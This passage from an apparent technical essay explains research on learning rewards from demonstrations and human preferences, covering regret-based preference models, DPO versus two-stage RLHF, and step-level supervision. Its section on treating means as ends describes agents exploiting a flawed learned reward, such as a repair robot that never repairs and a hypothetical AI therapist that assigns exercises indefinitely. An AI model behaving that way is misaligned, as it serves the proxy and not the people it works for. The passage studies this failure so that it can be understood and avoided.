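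One change that helps is to have the robot commit to a short sequence of actions, or chunk, before it looks at its situation again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that an ordinary copier's error can grow as 2^*H* over *H* steps, while chunks of *k* actions limit the growth to about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*), provided the learner predicts whole chunks well. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300. Predicting each action from an older state gives the same improvement, so the robot doesn't need to commit to a chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunks alongside another remedy, collecting more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain copying works well if the expert's demonstrations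 are spread widely enough.

### When an inferred reward transfers

The usual argument for inferring rewards is that a reward can still be useful when the environment changes. If the buses stopped running, a learner that copied Nora's behaviour would still go to the bus stop, while one that knew her rewards, and knew the buses had stopped, would walk. But this works only if the learner has the right rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to slightly different environments, and under which a reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any other environment.

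In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert. After some initial demonstrations, their algorithm picks the environment in which the expert's choices depend most on what is still uncertain about the reward. They tested it on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from only one of them, and then had to act in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two environments. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some environments are much more alike than others.

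| Method | Where the learner watched the expert | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer the reward | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Infer the reward | all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer the reward | environments the algorithm chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring the reward was worse than copying the expert. In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and copying the expert across varied environments also did fairly well, with a loss of 4.91. In the unevenly varied sets, copying had a loss of 24.47, and choosing the environments carefully made a large difference. When all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, copying was about as good as inferring it.

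The most informative environment can be one in which the expert fails. In another experiment, the expert moved through mazes with up to three rewarded goals, and the algorithm often chose mazes whose walls blocked every goal. If the expert wanders at random in such a maze, the algorithm can infer that all the squares within reach are equally good. By choosing its mazes, a version of the algorithm with no initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100.

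Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other depends on features of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect the expert's choices in any of the old ones, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it.

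## People comparing short stretches of behaviour in a delivery game

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge how others do it. We can show them two segments of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and look for a reward function that explains their answers. The reward function we find depends on whether they judge the results in the segments or the quality of the choices.

Suppose an agent on a grid loses one point for every move until it reaches a goal. In one segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away, so it loses two points in each. Someone who judged the segments only by points lost would be indifferent, but most people would probably prefer the first.

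### Two ways to score a segment

Most systems that learn from such comparisons, including those that train language models, assume that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regrets instead. For a segment with states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ:

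partial return = *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ

regret = [V(*s*₁) − Q(*s*₁, *a*₁)] + … + [V(*s*ₙ) − Q(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)]

Here V and Q are the value and Q-value under the best policy. Both accounts then use the Bradley–Terry model.

On the grid, a move away from the goal loses a point and makes the remaining journey one move longer, so it has a regret of 2. The segment that heads away from the goal has a regret of 4, and the other has a regret of 0. People should prefer the segment with a regret of 0 about 98 per cent of the time if they judge by regret, and half the time if they judge by partial return.

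When every action has a certain result, the formula for regret simplifies to

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Someone who judges by regret therefore considers where a segment starts and where it leaves the agent, as well as the rewards along the way. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the segment ends just before the crash. In another segment, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second's and the first car hasn't crashed yet.

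The two accounts coincide if each action has only one possible result and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so only the partial returns can differ. If results depend on chance, the accounts can disagree even about complete trajectories. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high return but may still have been a bad choice.

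### The safe action and the risky one

Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show what comparisons of results can miss. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. With a prize of 9, the risky action averages −0.5, so the agent should play safe, but with a prize of 11 it averages 0.5, so the agent should take the risk.

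| Segment | Partial return, prize of 9 | Regret, prize of 9 | Partial return, prize of 11 | Regret, prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the risk and win | 9 | 0.5 | 11 | 0 |
| play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| take the risk and lose | −10 | 0.5 | −10 | 0 |

Someone who compares results without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whichever prize is on offer. These answers give only the order of the results, so a learner can't tell from them which action is best. Someone who compares choices already takes the odds into account, so they prefer the safe segment if the prize is 9 and either risky segment if it is 11.

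In principle, errors would help a learner tell how large the prize is, as they did with the umbrella. A Bradley–Terry judge who compared results would mistakenly prefer playing safe over winning in about one of every 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about one of every 60,000 if it were 11. But the learner would need tens of thousands of answers to notice the difference, and would have to trust that the errors followed the model exactly.

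Comparisons of results can also fail to show which choice is better when nothing is left to chance. Suppose a taxi home costs 10, and the alternative is two bus rides with equal fares. One bus ride costs less than the taxi whether each fare is 4 or 6, so comparisons of one-step segments give the same answers in both cases. But the two rides together cost 8 in the first case and 12 in the second, so the taxi is the better choice only in the second.

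Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments of a given length always determine which policies are best. This holds even if people make errors, provided they choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time. The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when every choice in it is optimal. These segments rank highest, so we can identify the best actions from them.

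They also prove that partial return lacks this guarantee in three situations:

- people compare results without error, as in the gamble;
- a task can last for different numbers of steps, because adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison between segments of equal length but can change the best policy;
- segments have only one step and the discount factor is unknown, because a single reward shows nothing about how much later rewards count.

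The second problem can reverse the purpose of a task. If we add 2 to every reward on the grid, each move earns a point instead of losing one, and the best policy is to never reach the goal. Yet the difference in partial return between any two equally long segments within the journey stays the same.

The guarantee for regret requires more from the judges, who must already recognise the best choices, and it gives us only the best policies for the environment they had in mind. Nora and Omar, whose rewards differed by a potential-based change, would give identical answers about the quality of choices, because such changes leave every advantage the same. We could tell them apart if they compared results instead, because going to the bus stop gives Nora 3 points more than walking home but gives Omar 7 more.

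### What people did in the delivery game

To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues asked 143 online workers to compare segments from a game. A van moves around a 10 by 10 grid, losing 1 for each square of ordinary road and 2 for each square of brick. Some squares have a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50.

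The researchers taught the subjects these rewards as sums of money and told them the aim was to make as much as possible. The subjects practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences.

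The researchers knew the rewards, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test which predicted the subjects' answers better. They measured each model's error as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the subject's actual answer.

| Model | Average loss | Roughly equivalent probability for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50 per cent |
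| Partial return | 0.62 | 54 per cent |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57 per cent |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model came close to predicting them all. The game was designed to be hard to play perfectly, so people could not always recognise the best choice. Even among pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

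The researchers then hid the rewards from a learning program and had it infer them from the answers. With 181 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies were nearly always slightly better. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often.

The researchers collected 375 of the 1,812 preferences specifically to improve the partial-return model's performance, adding types of pairs that the first round lacked. Without these 375, the model led to policies that did worse than moving at random.

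Knox and colleagues also generated 100 variants of the game and simulated judges who followed one model or the other. Each learning program used answers from judges who followed its own model, so this tested how much each program could learn if people behaved exactly as assumed. The program using the regret model reached near-optimal performance in more of the games at every size of data set, whether or not the answers contained errors.

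The drawback is the computation required, because the best policy and the regret of every segment may change each time the program adjusts its estimate of the rewards. The researchers computed a collection of policies in advance and used the best of them for each new estimate, so they didn't have to solve the game again each time. This worked for a game with six kinds of reward, but a good collection may be hard to find for a complicated task.

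Teaching people the rewards made it possible to compare the models, but it meant the experiment tested only how people turn known rewards into judgments. People who judge by their own values may be less sure what those values are, or which actions serve them best.

### Reading judgments of choices as rewards

Systems that assume people judge by partial return often work well, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. These systems give every step a score, adjust the scores until the totals fit people's answers, and then treat the scores as rewards. But a segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so the scores that fit are advantages.

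This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exactly right. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always choosing a best action. For the traveller in the earlier example, going to the stop and waiting there both score 0, while walking home scores −1 from the office and −2 from the stop. A traveller who maximised the total would still take the bus.

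The scores can even make learning easier, because an agent doesn't need to look ahead to see which action is best. In simulations, a standard learning method found good policies with less experience when Knox and colleagues gave it estimated advantages instead of the true rewards.

Estimated scores can all be wrong by the same amount, however, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. Suppose the traveller can also walk back from the stop to the office in ten minutes, with an advantage of −2. A round trip from the office to the stop and back then scores 0 − 2 = −2. If every score is too high by 1.1, the round trip scores 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, and a traveller who maximised the total would walk back and forth forever instead of going home.

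A traveller who chose the action with the highest score would not have this problem, because adding a constant leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. The policies performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the loops explained which policy did better. An agent that maximises the total will never finish if some loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it would do better to keep going.

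One remedy is to include segments that reach the end of the task early and fill their remaining steps with scores of 0. For the traveller, "wait, arrive home, stay home" and "go to the stop, wait" both have zero regret, so people should be indifferent between them. If every score before arrival were 1.1 too high, the totals would be 1.1 and 2.2, which doesn't fit that indifference. In the simulations, including these segments brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

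### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a similar mistake, confusing the reward in a state with the value of being there, can lead to the worst possible behaviour. A state can have a high value merely because it leads to something good, so a learner that confuses the two treats a means as an end.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as stages in a repair robot's work. The robot waits for a call, which comes with probability 0.1 at each step. It then sets out its tools, for a reward of −1, and makes the repair, for a reward of 13. After the repair it goes back to waiting. The robot can also keep setting out its tools instead of starting the repair.

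| State | Reward | Value compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| waiting for a call | 0 | 0 |
| setting out the tools | −1 | 10 |
| making the repair | 13 | 12 |

If the robot works properly, a cycle takes 12 steps on average, of which 10 are spent waiting. The robot earns 13 − 1 = 12 points per cycle, or one point per step.

If the robot receives the values as its rewards, setting out the tools repeatedly earns 10 per step. A full cycle earns 10 + 12 = 22 in 12 steps, less than 2 per step, so the robot never starts the repair. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

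A small amount of confusion is enough to get the robot stuck. With a mixture of 80 per cent reward and 20 per cent value, setting out the tools earns 1.2 per step, more than the 1.17 or so from a full cycle. If calls come once in 100 steps and a repair earns 103, a mixture with 2 per cent value has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the robot will get stuck if calls are rare enough and repairs valuable enough.

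They suggest the danger is greatest when an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in states with high value and low reward. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods. A program that learned a reward for the exercises themselves might keep assigning them indefinitely, since a cured patient would no longer need them. In realistic cases like this, the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

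### Why one mistake is harmless and the other is not

The two results differ because values are assigned to states and advantages to choices. The robot reaches a high-value state every time it sets out the tools. But choosing to set them out again has an advantage of −2, because the robot loses a point and uses up a step in which it would otherwise earn one point on average. If the robot received exact advantages as rewards, it would get 0 for working properly and −2 for every extra step with the tools, so it would go on to the repair.

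Both mistakes can arise from the same answers, depending on what the learner can score. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people compare segments by adding the value of the final state to the rewards. If each action's result is certain and both segments start in the same state, this gives the same preferences as regret, because the starting value cancels out. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learner can score only states, and people compare single steps from the same state, the best fit gives each state its value as its reward. A learner that can score actions in each state can find the advantages instead.

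Even then, comparing single steps from the same state doesn't fully determine the scores, because adding the same amount to every action's score there changes no answer. Suppose both scores at the tools are too high by 3, so that starting the repair scores 3 and setting out the tools again scores 1. A robot that picks the action with the higher score still starts the repair, but one that treats the scores as rewards gets stuck setting out the tools, because that earns 1 per step while working properly earns only 3 in every 12 steps. An estimated advantage used as a reward can therefore fail in the same way as a value.

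*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a way to separate means from ends. The learner assumes that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its final state, rather than by its rewards alone, and it estimates the reward and value functions from their answers. In the robot's case, single steps from one state wouldn't be enough, because the reward for the shared starting state cancels out. Longer segments would help because they also differ in the rewards of the states along the way.

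### Influencing how people judge

We could also try to change people's judgments to fit the learner's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards judging either results or choices. They again taught everyone the rewards, so the aim was to change how people used them to compare segments.

In the first trial, which had about 40 people in each group, the screen showed the partial return or the regret of each segment. This wouldn't be possible in practice, because someone who could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards. In the other trials, with 9 or 10 people in each group, the researchers trained subjects to work out one of the scores or changed the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the segment with the better score.

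| Trial | Partial return: not steered | Partial return: steered | Regret: not steered | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In all four trials, regret was a better match than partial return for the answers of people who had not been steered. People also seemed to find regret more reasonable. After the training, subjects rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

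Training people to judge by regret didn't carry over to a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned about partial return, and were less confident that they could work out the score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them, and suggest teaching people to judge by intuition instead. The regret group also had less room to improve, since untrained people's judgements already matched regret 72.9 per cent of the time.

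People were usually asked, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because many people were already judging the paths that way.

In most trials, steering people towards a model also improved the policies learned with that model. The main exception was training people to judge by partial return. Their answers fitted the model better, but the learned rewards were often poor. The researchers had chosen the segments mostly at random, so there were few pairs in which one segment ended early. Adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs improved the results, which suggests that the shortage was at least partly the cause.

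### Good choices and good luck

In all these games, the result of every action was certain, so a segment with low regret also left the agent in a good position, given where it started and what it earned. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether people were judging the choices themselves or their consequences, including those that came after the segment.

To separate the two, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random. Entering is a good gamble only when the destination is far away, but a bad gamble can still turn out well. Among ten people who saw the usual question, a rule that judged each segment by its rewards and the van's change in position matched 67.8 per cent of the answers. Regret, which ignores luck, matched 65.9 per cent. When the question asked about decision-making, regret matched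 61.2 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

We therefore have better evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment than that they ignore luck. In the gamble with prizes of 9 and 11, someone who considers the agent's final position but doesn't ignore luck will still rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whichever prize is on offer. If people judge this way, we can't learn from their answers which action is best, even though the answers are free of errors and take into account more than partial return.

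Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. People could say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and separately that buying the ticket was a mistake. The first answer is about the outcomes and the second is about the action, so together they provide more information than either alone.

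## Learning a policy directly from preferences or learning a reward first

Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. We can treat each answer as a trajectory in which each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Because both answers are complete and the actions have no random effects, it shouldn't matter here whether people judge by results or by choices.

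Developers can use these comparisons to learn a reward for answers and then train a policy to maximise it, which is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can instead fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

### Reading the reward off the policy

In the two-stage method, developers fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the policy to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this training. They penalise such moves because the learned reward is accurate only for answers like those people compared. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise the average, over the answers *y* it gives, of

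*r*(*y*) − β ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

where *r* is the reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy, π₁, multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and then rescales:

π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β ln[π₁(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β ln *Z*

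We can check that π₁ is best by substituting this for the reward in the first expression, which becomes β ln *Z* − β ln[π(*y*)/π₁(*y*)]. The first term is the same for every policy. The average of ln[π(*y*)/π₁(*y*)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₁, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Therefore, no policy does better than π₁.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 80 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward then exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose also that the reference policy gives B four times as often as A, and β is 1.

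| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.39 | 0 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| That probability × exp(reward) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ln(best/reference) | 0.92 | −0.47 |

The numbers in the last row differ by 1.39, as the rewards do. Adding ln *Z*, which is 0.47, to both gives the rewards. If the rewards had been 11.39 and 10, *Z* would have been larger but the best policy would have been the same. The policy therefore shows how much better A is than B, but not whether A is better than an answer to a different prompt.

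Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned this identity into a training method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO gives each answer a score of β ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] and adjusts the policy until the scores fit people's comparisons. The scores leave out β ln *Z*, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels in comparisons between two answers. In the example, the scores fit when they differ by 1.39, which happens when the policy gives each answer half the time. The two-stage method finds the same policy. If we halve β, the best policy gives answer A 80 per cent of the time, and both methods again find it.

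Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with larger changes when the current scores rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO also needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate new answers during training.

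### A gap that should not exist

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum at each stage. If there is a reference policy, the policies that fit the data best must also be among those the model can represent. The result holds however few comparisons there are.

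Swamy and colleagues cite many studies in which the two-stage method did better than learning a policy directly. We might expect it to do worse, because learning a reward can lose information from the comparisons, and the answers the policy writes during the second stage add no new human judgments.

They tested this on summaries of forum posts, using language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they used DPO's training procedure for both methods. In the direct method, they applied it to the human comparisons. In the two-stage method, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and they applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

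The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and measured each policy's win rate, the percentage of comparisons its summaries won. The two-stage method led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed about the same as they increased the number of human comparisons. A reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned directly from the same data.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

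- Practising on its own answers might help the policy in itself. But the reward model that labels those answers learned everything it knows about people's preferences from the original comparisons.
- The direct method might fail to keep the policy close enough to the reference. But adding an explicit penalty in earlier studies had not closed the gap, and both methods here used the same form of penalty.
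- The extra answers might make the best policy easier to find, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the solution is already determined. But nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But the reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the training summaries came from a single policy.

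They found more support for the idea that reward models generalise better. A model that scored whole summaries predicted unseen human comparisons more accurately than one that added up token scores, as DPO does. The whole-summary model was also better at picking good summaries from a policy's output. This doesn't explain why the same network, trained on the same data, should learn one kind of score better than the other.

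### Judging and producing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network tends to need fewer examples to learn a simple function, even if it is large enough to represent a complicated one. The first stage, which learns the reward, can therefore find a simple reward from limited data. The second stage, which learns the policy, has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while the direct method searches all policies.

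They illustrate the difference with a maze. We can learn the reward by seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall over all other routes. To learn the policy from comparisons, we would need to know the best direction from every square. Ng and Russell relied on a similar difference when they argued for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

A reward and its best policy determine each other, apart from a term that depends on the prompt, but one may be harder to learn than the other. Computing the policy from the reward requires planning or reinforcement learning, while computing the scores for each token from the policy requires only a logarithm, because these scores are Q-values and already take into account how the answer could continue. A learner that fits the scores directly therefore has to learn the results of planning from people's comparisons.

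Suppose the first token of an answer can be X or Y. X has a reward of 1, with no later reward. Y has a reward of 0, but under the reference policy the next token is equally likely to have a reward of 3 or 0. With β at 1, the possible continuations add ln[(e³ + 1)/2], or about 2.36, to the score for Y. If the reference policy chooses X and Y equally often, the best policy starts with Y about 80 per cent of the time, although X has the higher immediate reward. Changing the reference policy's probabilities after Y would change the score for Y, even if every reward stayed the same.

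To test their explanation, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks in which judging is no easier than producing. They first limited summaries to two words, so that writing one required almost no planning. The two-stage method's advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. It may also have shrunk because the direct method was already close to producing the best possible two-word summaries.

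The second test avoids that problem. The researchers replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A judge that knows the human summaries well enough to compute this score could copy them, so writing a high-scoring summary is as easy as judging one. The two-stage method gave no improvement over the direct method. Further training with the direct method still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached the maximum score.

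Their explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, since the comparisons would then determine the best choice at every point in every answer. The gap had not begun to close with the full set of about 93,000 comparisons, and Swamy and colleagues conclude that learning to write summaries directly would take far more data.

They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of the policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. A much larger reward model did no better. This supports the claim that judging summaries is relatively simple. But nearly all their evidence comes from one kind of task, and they describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

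A robotics study also found that it helps to judge proposed actions before choosing one. In *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to open objects, such as cupboards, whose appearance doesn't show how they open. One program proposed several actions, and a second chose among them using the results of earlier attempts. The robot failed to open 2 per cent of the objects, compared with 20 per cent when a single program used the same history to produce actions. However, the second program learned from scores in a simulator and chose actions while the robot was working, so the study doesn't test whether learning a reward first produces a better policy.

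### When one of the models is too small

The two methods can also differ when a model can't represent what it is supposed to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares them assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

| | The reward model is adequate | The reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| The policy model is adequate | both find the best policy | direct learning is at least as good |
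| The policy model is too limited | learning the reward first is at least as good | either can win |

One of their examples has three answers. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy chooses each answer a third of the time, and β is 1. Suppose the policy model's features place C halfway between A and B, so that the model's score for C must be the average of its scores for A and B.

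The direct method fits a policy to the comparisons. People choose A over B half the time, and each of these beats C equally often, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The policy then gives C, the bad answer, a third of the time. The two-stage method learns the true rewards and then looks for the policy with the highest reward, which can strongly favour A or B over the other. When the scores for A and B can differ by at most 4, this policy gives C only 12 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new comparisons during direct training doesn't help here, even with a sampling method designed for the purpose.

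If we put the same restriction on the reward model instead, the result is reversed. The learned reward is equal for all three answers, so the second stage leaves the reference policy unchanged. An unrestricted policy trained directly on the preferences gives the bad answer about three times in a million.

When the policy model and the reward model are both too limited but can express the same rewards, the two methods give the same policy. Collecting new comparisons during direct training can then do better than either method, because it concentrates the data on answers the current policy gives.

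Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied the correct reward, the two-stage method performed better. When they froze most of the reward model, direct learning performed better. The first experiment doesn't show that the reward would have been easy to learn, because the researchers supplied it.

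They suggest that a weak reward model may also explain why DPO beat the two-stage method in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments. In other studies they cite, the two-stage method won when it had a good or perfect reward.

### How many comparisons each method needs

An earlier analysis shows how the amount of data affects the choice. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d*ᵣ features and that a policy's scores are weighted sums of *d*ₚ features. With *n* comparisons, and leaving out constants and the cost of the penalty itself, the amount by which each method falls short of the best policy is about:

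- learning the reward first: √(*d*ᵣ/*n*)
- learning directly: *d*ₚ/(β*n*)

The penalty keeps the policy from fully maximising the reward. To balance this loss of reward against the error in learning, the direct method should use a β of about √(*d*ₚ/*n*), which makes its shortfall √(*d*ₚ/*n*). If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 10,000, the direct method needs about 100 times as many comparisons as learning the reward first.

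If β stays fixed, learning directly eventually gives the smaller shortfall, because its shortfall is proportional to 1/*n*, while that of learning the reward first is proportional to 1/√*n*. With β at 1 and the same numbers of features, the two shortfalls are equal at a million comparisons. At 100 million, the shortfall is 0.001 for learning the reward first and 0.0001 for learning directly. But with β at 1, the loss that these formulas leave out could be much larger than either.

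Direct learning can also do better if no weighted sum of the reward's features matches what people want. Nika and colleagues' upper bound on the two-stage method's shortfall then includes an error term that more data can't remove. The direct method can reduce the corresponding term by lowering β as the amount of data grows, if its own features can represent the best policy.

Shi and colleagues show that learning the reward first can require fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly, even when the reward and policy models have the same number of features. In their example, an answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only *k* of its *d* features. The best policy for choosing the first token also depends on what could follow it, which can depend on all *d* features. With *n* comparisons, the average squared error in the estimated reward differences is at least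 about *d*/*n* for the direct method, while learning the reward separately can reduce it to about (*k* ln *d*)/*n*.

They cite a study in which a good reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, *k* ln *d* is about 345, so learning the reward would need about a third as many comparisons as learning the policy directly.

The theorem is less useful in practice than this suggests. The method that achieves the smaller error has to check all of the roughly 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50 features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, but its guaranteed error is only √((*k* ln *d*)/*n*). Their lower limit for direct learning applies only when there are at least about *d*² comparisons, which is a million here. With a million comparisons, the faster method's guaranteed error is about 0.019, compared with about 0.001 for direct learning.

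Their experiments provide better evidence that the advantage is real. With 1,000 to 9,000 answer comparisons, a separately trained reward model outperformed the reward implied by DPO as the data became scarcer. They also cite a 2026 study by Razin and others, which found that DPO learned rewards less well in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

### Choosing what to learn

These results suggest learning the reward first when it is simpler than the policy that maximises it and the reward model can represent it. They suggest learning the policy directly when the policy is just as simple as the reward, or when the reward model cannot represent the reward. When both methods would work equally well, direct learning has the advantage of using fewer resources.

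The rule also helps answer Christiano's commenter. Even when utilities for actions and for outcomes are exact transforms of each other, one can take much more data to learn than the other. For summaries, the reward, which is a preference over outcomes, was the simpler function, but neither was simpler when the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE-L.

Swamy and colleagues expect learning the reward first to have a larger advantage in tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns or work by agents taking many actions, though they did not test this. A reward for the final result might stay simple in such tasks, while the best action at each step would depend on more of what could follow.

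## Feedback on every step or only on the final result

The people who compared forum summaries judged each summary as a whole. They could also have judged its parts, which takes more work but gives a learner more information. Machine-learning researchers call feedback on each step process supervision and feedback on the final result outcome supervision. A score for a final result expresses a preference over outcomes, but a score for a step expresses a preference over actions only if it measures how good the choice to take that step was.

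### What a step label can mean

A label on a step may give the reward earned at that step, the advantage of taking the step, or whether the step is correct. Suppose a student gets one point for the right answer to a mathematics problem and nothing for the working, and currently has a 0.6 chance of getting it right. The student's next step will be a useful substitution with probability 0.5, a restatement of the equation with probability 0.3, or a sign error with probability 0.2.

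| Next step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward | Advantage | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful substitution | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| restatement | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| sign error | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

A step's Q-value is the chance of success after it, given how this student usually works. Its advantage is the Q-value minus 0.6, the chance of success before the step. Only the advantage evaluates the step as an action, by measuring how much it changes the chance of success. The reward is the same for all three steps, and correctness doesn't distinguish the substitution from the restatement, since both are correct. A second sign error that cancelled the first would be incorrect but would have a positive advantage, because it would raise the chance of success.

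### Early experiments on mathematics problems

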